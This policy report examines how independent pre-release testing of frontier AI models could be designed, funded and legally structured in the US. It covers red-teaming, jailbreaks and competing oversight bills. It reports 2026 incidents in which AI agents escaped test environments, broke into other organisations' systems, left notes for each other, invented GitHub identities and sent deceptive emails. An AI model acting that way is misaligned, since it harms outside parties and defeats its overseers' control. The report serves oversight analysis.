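# Industry-funded testing of frontier AI models before release: how to design it, who pays, and what it costs smaller developers

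## What pre-release testing is and why an industry-funded tester was proposed

In pre-release testing, someone other than the developer examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model before customers or the public can use it. The testing mostly concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. So far a handful of government offices, non-profit groups and security firms have done this testing, usually because a developer agreed to give them access. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent body that would test the most capable models before release and get most of its money from the AI industry. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were jointly planning such a body.

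### Testing a model and auditing a company

The basic tool of pre-release testing is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, OpenAI tested how far GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of summer 2026, could get towards a usable attack when working on the code of two web browsers, Chromium and Firefox. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in, but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below the "critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own risk framework.

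Testers also examine the safeguards around a model. In red-teaming, people or programs try to trick the model into giving help that its developer has trained it to refuse. A trick that works is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a very broad range of requests. A model may be very good at finding software flaws and still be fairly safe to sell if its safeguards work, so to assess the risk fully, a tester has to measure that ability with the safeguards off and then attack the safeguards.

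An audit is broader than a test of one model. The auditor checks whether the company's monitoring would notice a model misbehaving, whether staff fix the faults they find, and whether the company keeps its public promises. A test result applies only to one model in the set-up the testers tried, and OpenAI itself cautions that no evaluation can cover every product configuration or every multi-step attack. Outsiders can also learn something about the next release from a good audit, but a company can pass one and then release a model that nobody outside has tried to break.

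### Why outsiders, and why before release

Hacking is the danger with the most evidence behind it. In April 2026, a preview version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws with no fix yet) in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. People can use the same ability to repair software or to attack it. Only a check before release can give those repairing it a few weeks' head start.

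For biological weapons, the public case rests more on forecasts. Hassabis wrote that biological and nuclear risks "may soon emerge". In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said that within 18 months such capabilities could be in open-source models that no government controls. This is the judgement of one well-placed person, who was also promoting a plan at the time. Even if his forecast is wrong, the timing of tests matters for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once a developer publishes such a model, nobody can recall the copies, and testing can then only document the damage.

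Another concern is loss of control, where a model does things that neither its developer nor its user intended. This concern was mostly theoretical until several incidents in 2026. OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI researchers later traced the breach to agents that had been struggling with assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal code repository, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta disclosed a similar case.

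Nolan reports that two models also took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations that July, during hacking evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing office. These included inventing identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, and it traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, so the number overstates how often this would happen in ordinary use. The incidents are a reason to test models, but because they arose during tests, they are equally a reason to care who the tester is and how well it contains the models. In Meta's case, the model got out because Irregular, an outside firm, had misconfigured the test environment.

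The usual argument against developers doing this testing themselves is that they have an interest in the result. A developer that finds a serious problem late has to delay or weaken its product while rivals keep selling theirs, and Hassabis describes the labs as locked in an intense commercial and geopolitical race. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, raises the concern that the developer is both the creator of the technology and its main assessor. This can affect the result even if nobody cheats. In the browser test above, OpenAI set the threshold, ran the evaluation and interpreted the outcome, and at each step it could make reasonable choices that happened to favour release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did disclose the embarrassing incidents of 2026, but an outsider cannot tell whether there were others.

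### Who did the testing from 2024 to 2026

Developers did most pre-release testing themselves. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip, a standard AI processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and brought in outside experts to attack the safeguards by hand. A large lab can call on a range of outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), before Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and the company's own teams attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

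Private testers include commercial firms such as Irregular and non-profit research groups such as METR, led by Beth Barnes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests models for the American government. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure what the model can do when it does not refuse.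 The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

All of that testing depended on the developer's consent. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) also reports worry within the industry that CAISI lacks the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models properly. Some of those who raised this concern had an interest in it, because they were helping to plan a body that would compete with CAISI or supplement it. Hassabis argues that a serious tester needs scarce specialists and a great deal of computing power, so its funding must be substantial and will probably have to come mostly from industry. The need for substantial funding is hard to dispute, but the claim that most of it must come from industry is a guess about who will be willing to pay, since tax money would buy the same specialists and chips.

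### From the June order to the December deadlines

The Trump administration resisted most regulation of AI until the Mythos preview changed the politics. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies build a classified benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order expressly rules out reading any of this as a licensing requirement.

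A law firm warned in a note on Mondaq that taking part, though voluntary, might become close to compulsory in practice, because companies that stayed out risked national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation.

Within ten days the government had intervened in a release by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to ensure compliance. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic, an interested party, understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It maintained that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the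 model to read some code and fix the flaws, which publicly available rival models could already do. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces.

The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this outside testing settled nothing because nobody had agreed beforehand what result would count as a failure. Axios describes two and a half weeks of negotiation without established rules or protocol.

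That same month, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview on 26 June, for around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, and the general release followed on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". That was legally correct, but OpenAI had still held back a finished product for about two weeks.

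Hassabis published his essay on 14 July, five days after that release, and told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic had been "a bit of a wake-up call". He proposed replacing case-by-case bargaining with a private standards body under federal oversight, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that regulates US brokerage firms. The heads of several rival companies praised the plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all now wanted outside scrutiny before release, though they disagreed about who should make the final decision.

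Meanwhile, the agencies finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and officials briefed the large companies on 4 August. The framework covers hacking ability, as Stanciuc explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). It leaves biological weapons and loss of control to other arrangements. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, which annoyed smaller firms that had not been at the briefing.

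On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of Anthropic's employees. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and aimed to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. It also reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight, a large change from the July plan.

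The White House had apparently first considered a joint public-private regulator and even drafted an order for one, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

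On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The companies committed to what the accord calls "four layers of controls and audits", which Infosecurity Magazine describes. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives all the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On 4 October he announced a task force to coordinate federal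 work on AI.

The accord's outside check is an audit, as defined earlier, so a company could satisfy it without submitting any particular model to an outside test before release. Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December 2026, and CNA reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance. The 3 December meeting was the latest step as of 5 December.

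Each company will therefore choose its own auditor, and Kumari notes that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Under Hassabis's plan, too, most of the money would come from the companies whose models are tested. Accountants and credit-rating agencies have long worked on similar terms, with mixed results, which leaves open whether outsiders can trust a tester that depends on the companies it tests for its income.

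Axios points out that a complicated testing process would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for the largest labs, which already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts it requires. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, but a small company would lose that exemption once its models caught up, and without a large income it might not be able to afford the test.

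## Choosing what kind of body should test

Outsiders might trust an industry-funded tester if people outside the industry wrote its rules, checked its work and could stop a release. The plans circulating in December 2026 assign these roles very differently. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a private body, SAFA, with no government supervisor. Hassabis had proposed a private body that answers to the federal government. Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are government-approved private firms that check developers. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government employees would do the testing.

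| Plan | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Who can stop a release | Who supervises the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA, as reported in September 2026 | SAFA sets the standards | Outside testers, and perhaps SAFA | Only the developer, as far as is known | Nobody in government |
| Hassabis's proposal | The standards body, at first in consultation with the labs | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a failed test would keep a model off the US market | The federal government (no agency named) |
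| FRONTIER Act, July text | Each verifier chooses its own methods | Licensed private verifiers | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce Department regulator sets up the system | Private verifiers | The government, by withholding approval | The new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The government sets the standards | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce | Congress and the courts, as for any agency |

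### Hassabis's proposal, clause by clause

In his essay, Hassabis asks for a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives, which would still allow the tested companies a majority. He was stricter in his interview with Axios, where he said independent members would hold most of the seats and industry, government and open-source developers would share the rest. Some of the independent members would be winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He did not explain who would appoint the independent members. That omission matters because many of the field's leading scientists have worked for a large lab.

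Most of the money would come from industry, but Hassabis does not say how the companies would divide the bill.

The body would write the assessment protocols. For tests that touch on national security, it would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, the government research centres whose staff include the country's nuclear weapons designers. A purely private tester could hardly run these tests without them, because judging whether a model's advice on a nuclear device is correct requires classified information.

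Hassabis wants the body to consult developers on the first tests while it builds up its own staff. Later it would write "held-out" tests that no developer has seen, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Until then, developers will know roughly what the tests contain. Hassabis suggests revising the tests every quarter to begin with.

Participation would be voluntary at first. A lab would share a model up to 30 days before release and could release it whatever the result. Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", every model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market, including foreign and open-weight models. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the protocol had met that standard, what score would count as a pass, or where a company could appeal. The dispute over Fable 5 in June showed that anyone designing a testing body has to settle these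 questions. Compulsory testing would also need a new law, because a private body cannot bar models from the market on its own.

Besides testing, Hassabis would have the body help labs deal with serious weaknesses found after release and, if the danger seemed great enough, coordinate a slowdown among them. An agreement between competitors to hold back products raises antitrust questions. A July bill from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) would permit such coordination if its only purpose was to reduce AI security risks.

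The plan is attractive because it combines private salaries and quick decisions with a public mandate. Whether it could fulfil that mandate depends on the supervisor, but Hassabis says little about the supervisor beyond describing the body as federally overseen and pointing to FINRA.

### How FINRA works

In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to police themselves through private associations registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. FINRA, one of these associations, took its present form in 2007. It is a non-profit corporation, but the law generally requires firms that deal in securities with the American public to join it, and more than 3,000 firms belong.

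FINRA has to submit its rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative, inspect FINRA, and remove its directors for misconduct. On FINRA's board, governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it, and small firms elect some of the industry governors.

FINRA's examiners periodically visit member firms to review their records, and they visit riskier firms more often. If they find a violation, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a case before a hearing panel, which may fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court of appeals.

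A case from the 1990s suggests why the SEC's supervision matters. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, and the dealers' profits high. The dealers' own association, the NASD, which later became part of FINRA, was supposed to police them and had failed to do so. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which had to give at least half the seats on its board to people from outside the industry and spend $100 million on better enforcement. This is evidence by analogy, but an AI tester could easily find itself in the NASD's position, with influential members profiting from a practice it is supposed to stop.

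A supervisor can fail too. The SEC received repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud over some 16 years and missed it.

FINRA is also an awkward model for AI for reasons unrelated to supervision. It mostly polices how firms treat customers and handle money. It does not decide whether an investment is safe enough to sell, which is roughly what a pre-release tester would decide about a model. Its procedures are also too slow, since the SEC can take up to 240 days over a contested rule and Hassabis wants new tests every quarter. Publishing a held-out test for comment would also spoil it. A regulator overseeing an AI tester would probably have to approve the method for making and scoring tests and the consequences of failing, then inspect the tests themselves in private. It would need staff who can tell a good test from a poor one, so putting a private tester under a government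 office would reduce the government's need for expertise less than it first appears.

### SAFA: the FINRA model without the SEC

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. They kept FINRA as their model, but their body would have no regulator above it. Stan notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

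李 reports that SAFA would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and certify independent auditors. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation.

In September the working group had still not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members wanted to add tests to those CAISI already runs, but the group had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. SAFA may therefore end up writing standards and certifying other organizations' testers, which would be useful but much less than Hassabis proposed.

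Membership was also undecided. The planners did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to join the first round, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Meta may not want to join anyway. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat.

Several of the people under discussion for senior posts had worked in government, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. The pool is so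 small that an obvious candidate like Christiano already has ties to a company the tester would test and to the government office it would work alongside.

The best argument for SAFA is that it could exist within months, since it needs no act of Congress. It can also match the labs' salaries. Under a common standard, each of the three companies would lose less by being careful, because its two closest rivals would be accepting the same delays. And a private tester couldn't use export controls or defence contracts to punish a company that has annoyed the president.

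Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat and the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, accepts the point about common standards but doubts that companies can hold to them voluntarily. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he argues that the profit motive is too strong and that companies that put safety first risk falling behind those that don't. SAFA's reported design does little to address his concern. A company loses nothing by staying out, and unless the founders agree on penalties, a member whose model does badly could resign. The three companies and Microsoft had already founded an industry group for frontier safety, the Frontier Model Forum. A person who had worked with it told The Information that creating such organisations may not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes set them up in response to public worry.

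Customers or insurers could supply some of the missing pressure by requiring SAFA's certificate. But the more they relied on the certificate, the more it would matter that three competitors had designed it and that no outside authority could hear complaints.

### How much power a private body may hold

American constitutional law limits how much power Congress can give a private tester. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal set working hours for all the others. The Court objected that the law gave private parties power over businesses whose interests might conflict with their own. In 1940, the Court upheld a later law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission decided on them. Since then, courts have generally allowed private bodies to help with regulation if a government agency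 has authority over them and keeps the final word.

This problem does not arise as long as SAFA is voluntary, because its members would have agreed to its rules by contract. It would arise at the last stage of Hassabis's plan, when developers would have to pass the test to sell in the United States.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* is the closest case. Alpine, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel, argued that a private corporation had no right to put it out of business. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges reasoned that expulsion ends a brokerage's business at once, so a later review may come too late to save it. The ruling was preliminary and quite narrow. FINRA could continue its hearing against Alpine, and the court did not decide the wider challenge to FINRA's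 structure. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Horse racing has produced a broader dispute. In 2020 Congress recognised a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, held the scheme unconstitutional in 2022 because the FTC could not change the Authority's rules. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making but struck down the enforcement provisions, finding that the Authority investigated and penalised people largely on its own. Two other appeals courts upheld the whole scheme.

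On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court set these conflicting judgments aside and told the lower courts to reconsider the cases in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case, decided three days earlier, the Court had let a private company help calculate a charge on telephone carriers because the federal agency made the actual decision. The June orders did not settle how much enforcement a private body may do by itself.

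The cautious reading is that a private AI tester may write protocols, run tests and recommend blocking a release, but that a public official should impose the block. For a developer that depends on one flagship model, a block would look a lot like Alpine's expulsion. The developer could release the model during the official's review, so the law would need to let the official issue a short interim order in that period, as the FRONTIER Act does.

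### Private verifiers competing under licence

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, worked out the theory behind IVOs in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their scheme, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show their own methods achieve it. Every company in the field must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so the regulators compete to find methods that are effective and cheap. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails to maintain standards.

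In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which follows the scheme in part. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs, and each of the very largest developers would have to hire one. The IVO would assess whether the developer's safety plan, management and safeguards reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. The bill defines that level as one at which the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

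The bill *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the IVO access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO must report at least every six months, and its report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The IVO must also record any important restriction the developer places on its access. Its work covers models that a company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

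This resembles the audit described in the previous section more than a pre-release test, because a developer can release a model without waiting for the IVO's findings. The Secretary of Commerce can stop a release, but only if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning roughly a present or impending danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An IVO that finds such a risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for a renewable 90 days on a full one. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

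The July bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have found it much harder to use an export order against Fable 5 without giving reasons, though it might still have tried on other grounds.

Supporters like the bill's flexibility. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The best reason for the government not to simply give CAISI the money is that the necessary tests do not exist yet, as *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues. If nobody knows how to test for loss of control, it makes sense to let several organisations try different methods before the government settles on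 one.

The government also has to judge the verifiers, which is difficult. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, with the government revoking the licence of those whose work proves inadequate. That could work well for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for a regulator to compare one verifier's clients with another's. But catastrophes are too rare for that kind of comparison. The regulator would have to go by lesser incidents, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, or check the quality of the tests directly. To check the tests, it would need much of the expertise that the private market was supposed to supply.

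Competition may also be limited. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the tier of developers that must retain an IVO contains roughly five companies. A verifier might have only one or two clients, and losing one could ruin it. The bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on the risk to verifiers' independence.

Even Fathom sees a gap in the bill's enforcement. As drafted in July, the bill would let an IVO report a serious weakness and recommend a correction, but the Secretary could not suspend the model until the danger was imminent. Fathom wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before then.

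Trahan has since revised the bill. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the new version, according to her 19 November summary, would let states keep laws that protect the public better than the federal one, whereas the July bill barred them from imposing new duties on outside auditing and verification. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards.

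Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, but Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system, in which the developer of an advanced model needs approval before releasing it. This removes the main weakness of the FRONTIER Act, because the developer has to make its case before the public is exposed to the model. The drawback is that every covered release has to wait for an official decision, including the many that would prove harmless, and a slow or understaffed office could hold up the whole industry.

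Anthropic has circulated a much more restrained draft. Politico published the details in October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises them. Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each covered lab and its models periodically, and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are much like those in the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and that no other agency could act at all.

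Under the FRONTIER Act the government acts first and the company can then go to court, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge before it can act. Anthropic's preference is understandable after June. But the judge would be ruling on a forecast about a technology that few judges understand, possibly days before a release, and delay would favour the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

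### Government testers

The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have the government do the testing itself. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside the AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties.

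In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy. Some of the testing would be classified, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. OpenAI also called for mandatory government testing in a June 2026 policy paper, which proposed that CAISI test the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The company argued that democratic governments should make decisions about AI safety. Its work on SAFA three months later may have been a fallback rather than a change of mind, since the White House's own plan had stalled.

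Amodei has called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models. Anthropic's draft bill would give the government less power, because it would need a court order. Making the tester a public agency does not guarantee that public employees will do the testing. The FAA must certify each new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the technical checking, because they know the aircraft best. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticised how this had worked.

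A public tester has a legal mandate and an income that does not depend on pleasing a client. Its staff can also work with classified information. Schiff's own bill relies on private verifiers, but he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside the companies were among the most promising suggestions he had heard. A monitor who works there every day is likely to see things that a team with a few weeks' access to a finished model would miss. But the monitor may also come to share the company's views or hope for a job there, so an agency would need to rotate its staff and restrict their later employment.

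Congress could give CAISI more money, but expertise is harder to come by, because civil service salaries are far below what the labs pay.

Political abuse is a more serious worry. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that early government access to models could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware points out that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and that Anthropic had sued. The June export order came after that dispute. Nobody has shown that the two were connected, but it is reasonable to suspect that they were, and if testing were compulsory, every refusal would raise the same suspicion.

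A private body is not necessarily safer, because officials already influence releases without a statute. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards the handling of GPT-5.6 as government approval in practice. A law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would give officials less room to play favourites than they had in June. The FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders are the most detailed attempt at such safeguards so far, and Congress could apply similar rules to a public tester.

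Congress could also separate the power to stop a model from the job of testing it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The breach of Hugging Face, which came to light two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A shutdown law with these exclusions may therefore not cover the kind of incident that worried lawmakers.

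None of these bills is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and resists anything that might hold the industry back, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage, so even if the president signed it in spring 2027, routine government testing would not begin until late 2028. For at least a year or two, the testers will probably be private, working alongside CAISI's voluntary programme. SAFA's founders could prepare it for a later regulator without new legislation by giving outsiders a majority on its board and naming a panel from outside the industry to hear appeals.

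## Deciding which models must be tested

Developers release far more models than testers could examine closely, and most are harmless. A testing scheme therefore needs a coverage threshold, above which a model or its developer must undergo testing. American lawmakers usually base the threshold on the amount of computation used in training, often combined with the developer's revenue or spending. Hassabis would base it on benchmark scores, and the federal government's voluntary programme uses a classified test of hacking ability. Any threshold will sometimes be wrong, because it relies on predicting which models might be dangerous before anyone has tested them fully.

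### Computation and money

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several American texts set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. On Nvidia's H100 chips, a training run of that size would take very roughly 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. Newer chips do the same work for less. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, poses "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk.

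The main advantage of a threshold based on training computation is that developers can work out before training whether the rules will apply. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can determine this in advance and whether outsiders can verify it. Outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model crosses a computation threshold because developers often keep the figure secret.

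Even the developer may struggle to calculate how much computation a model's training used. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or the part of a failed run that engineers had to repeat. They also cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models of this type do better when given more time to work on a question, and a count of training operations excludes that extra computation.

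Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies rather than individual models, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Officials can track a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and a high threshold exempts start-ups. But a dangerous model from a small company would not have to be tested.

Revenue is a worse guide, because a lab can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything. Even so, California's heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope. A House draft of June 2026 also used the $500 million figure, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

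The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which followed in July, only partly solves this. Any developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases a new one. The developer also needs a safety plan and a yearly audit if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million over three years. It must hire an IVO once its spending reaches $10 billion and its revenue reaches $5 billion. A developer has to meet both the spending and revenue conditions to enter a higher tier, so a lab that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest one.

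### How a computation line drifts

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a different two-part threshold. The rules would cover a developer that has both trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI aims to limit the rules to a handful of rich companies.

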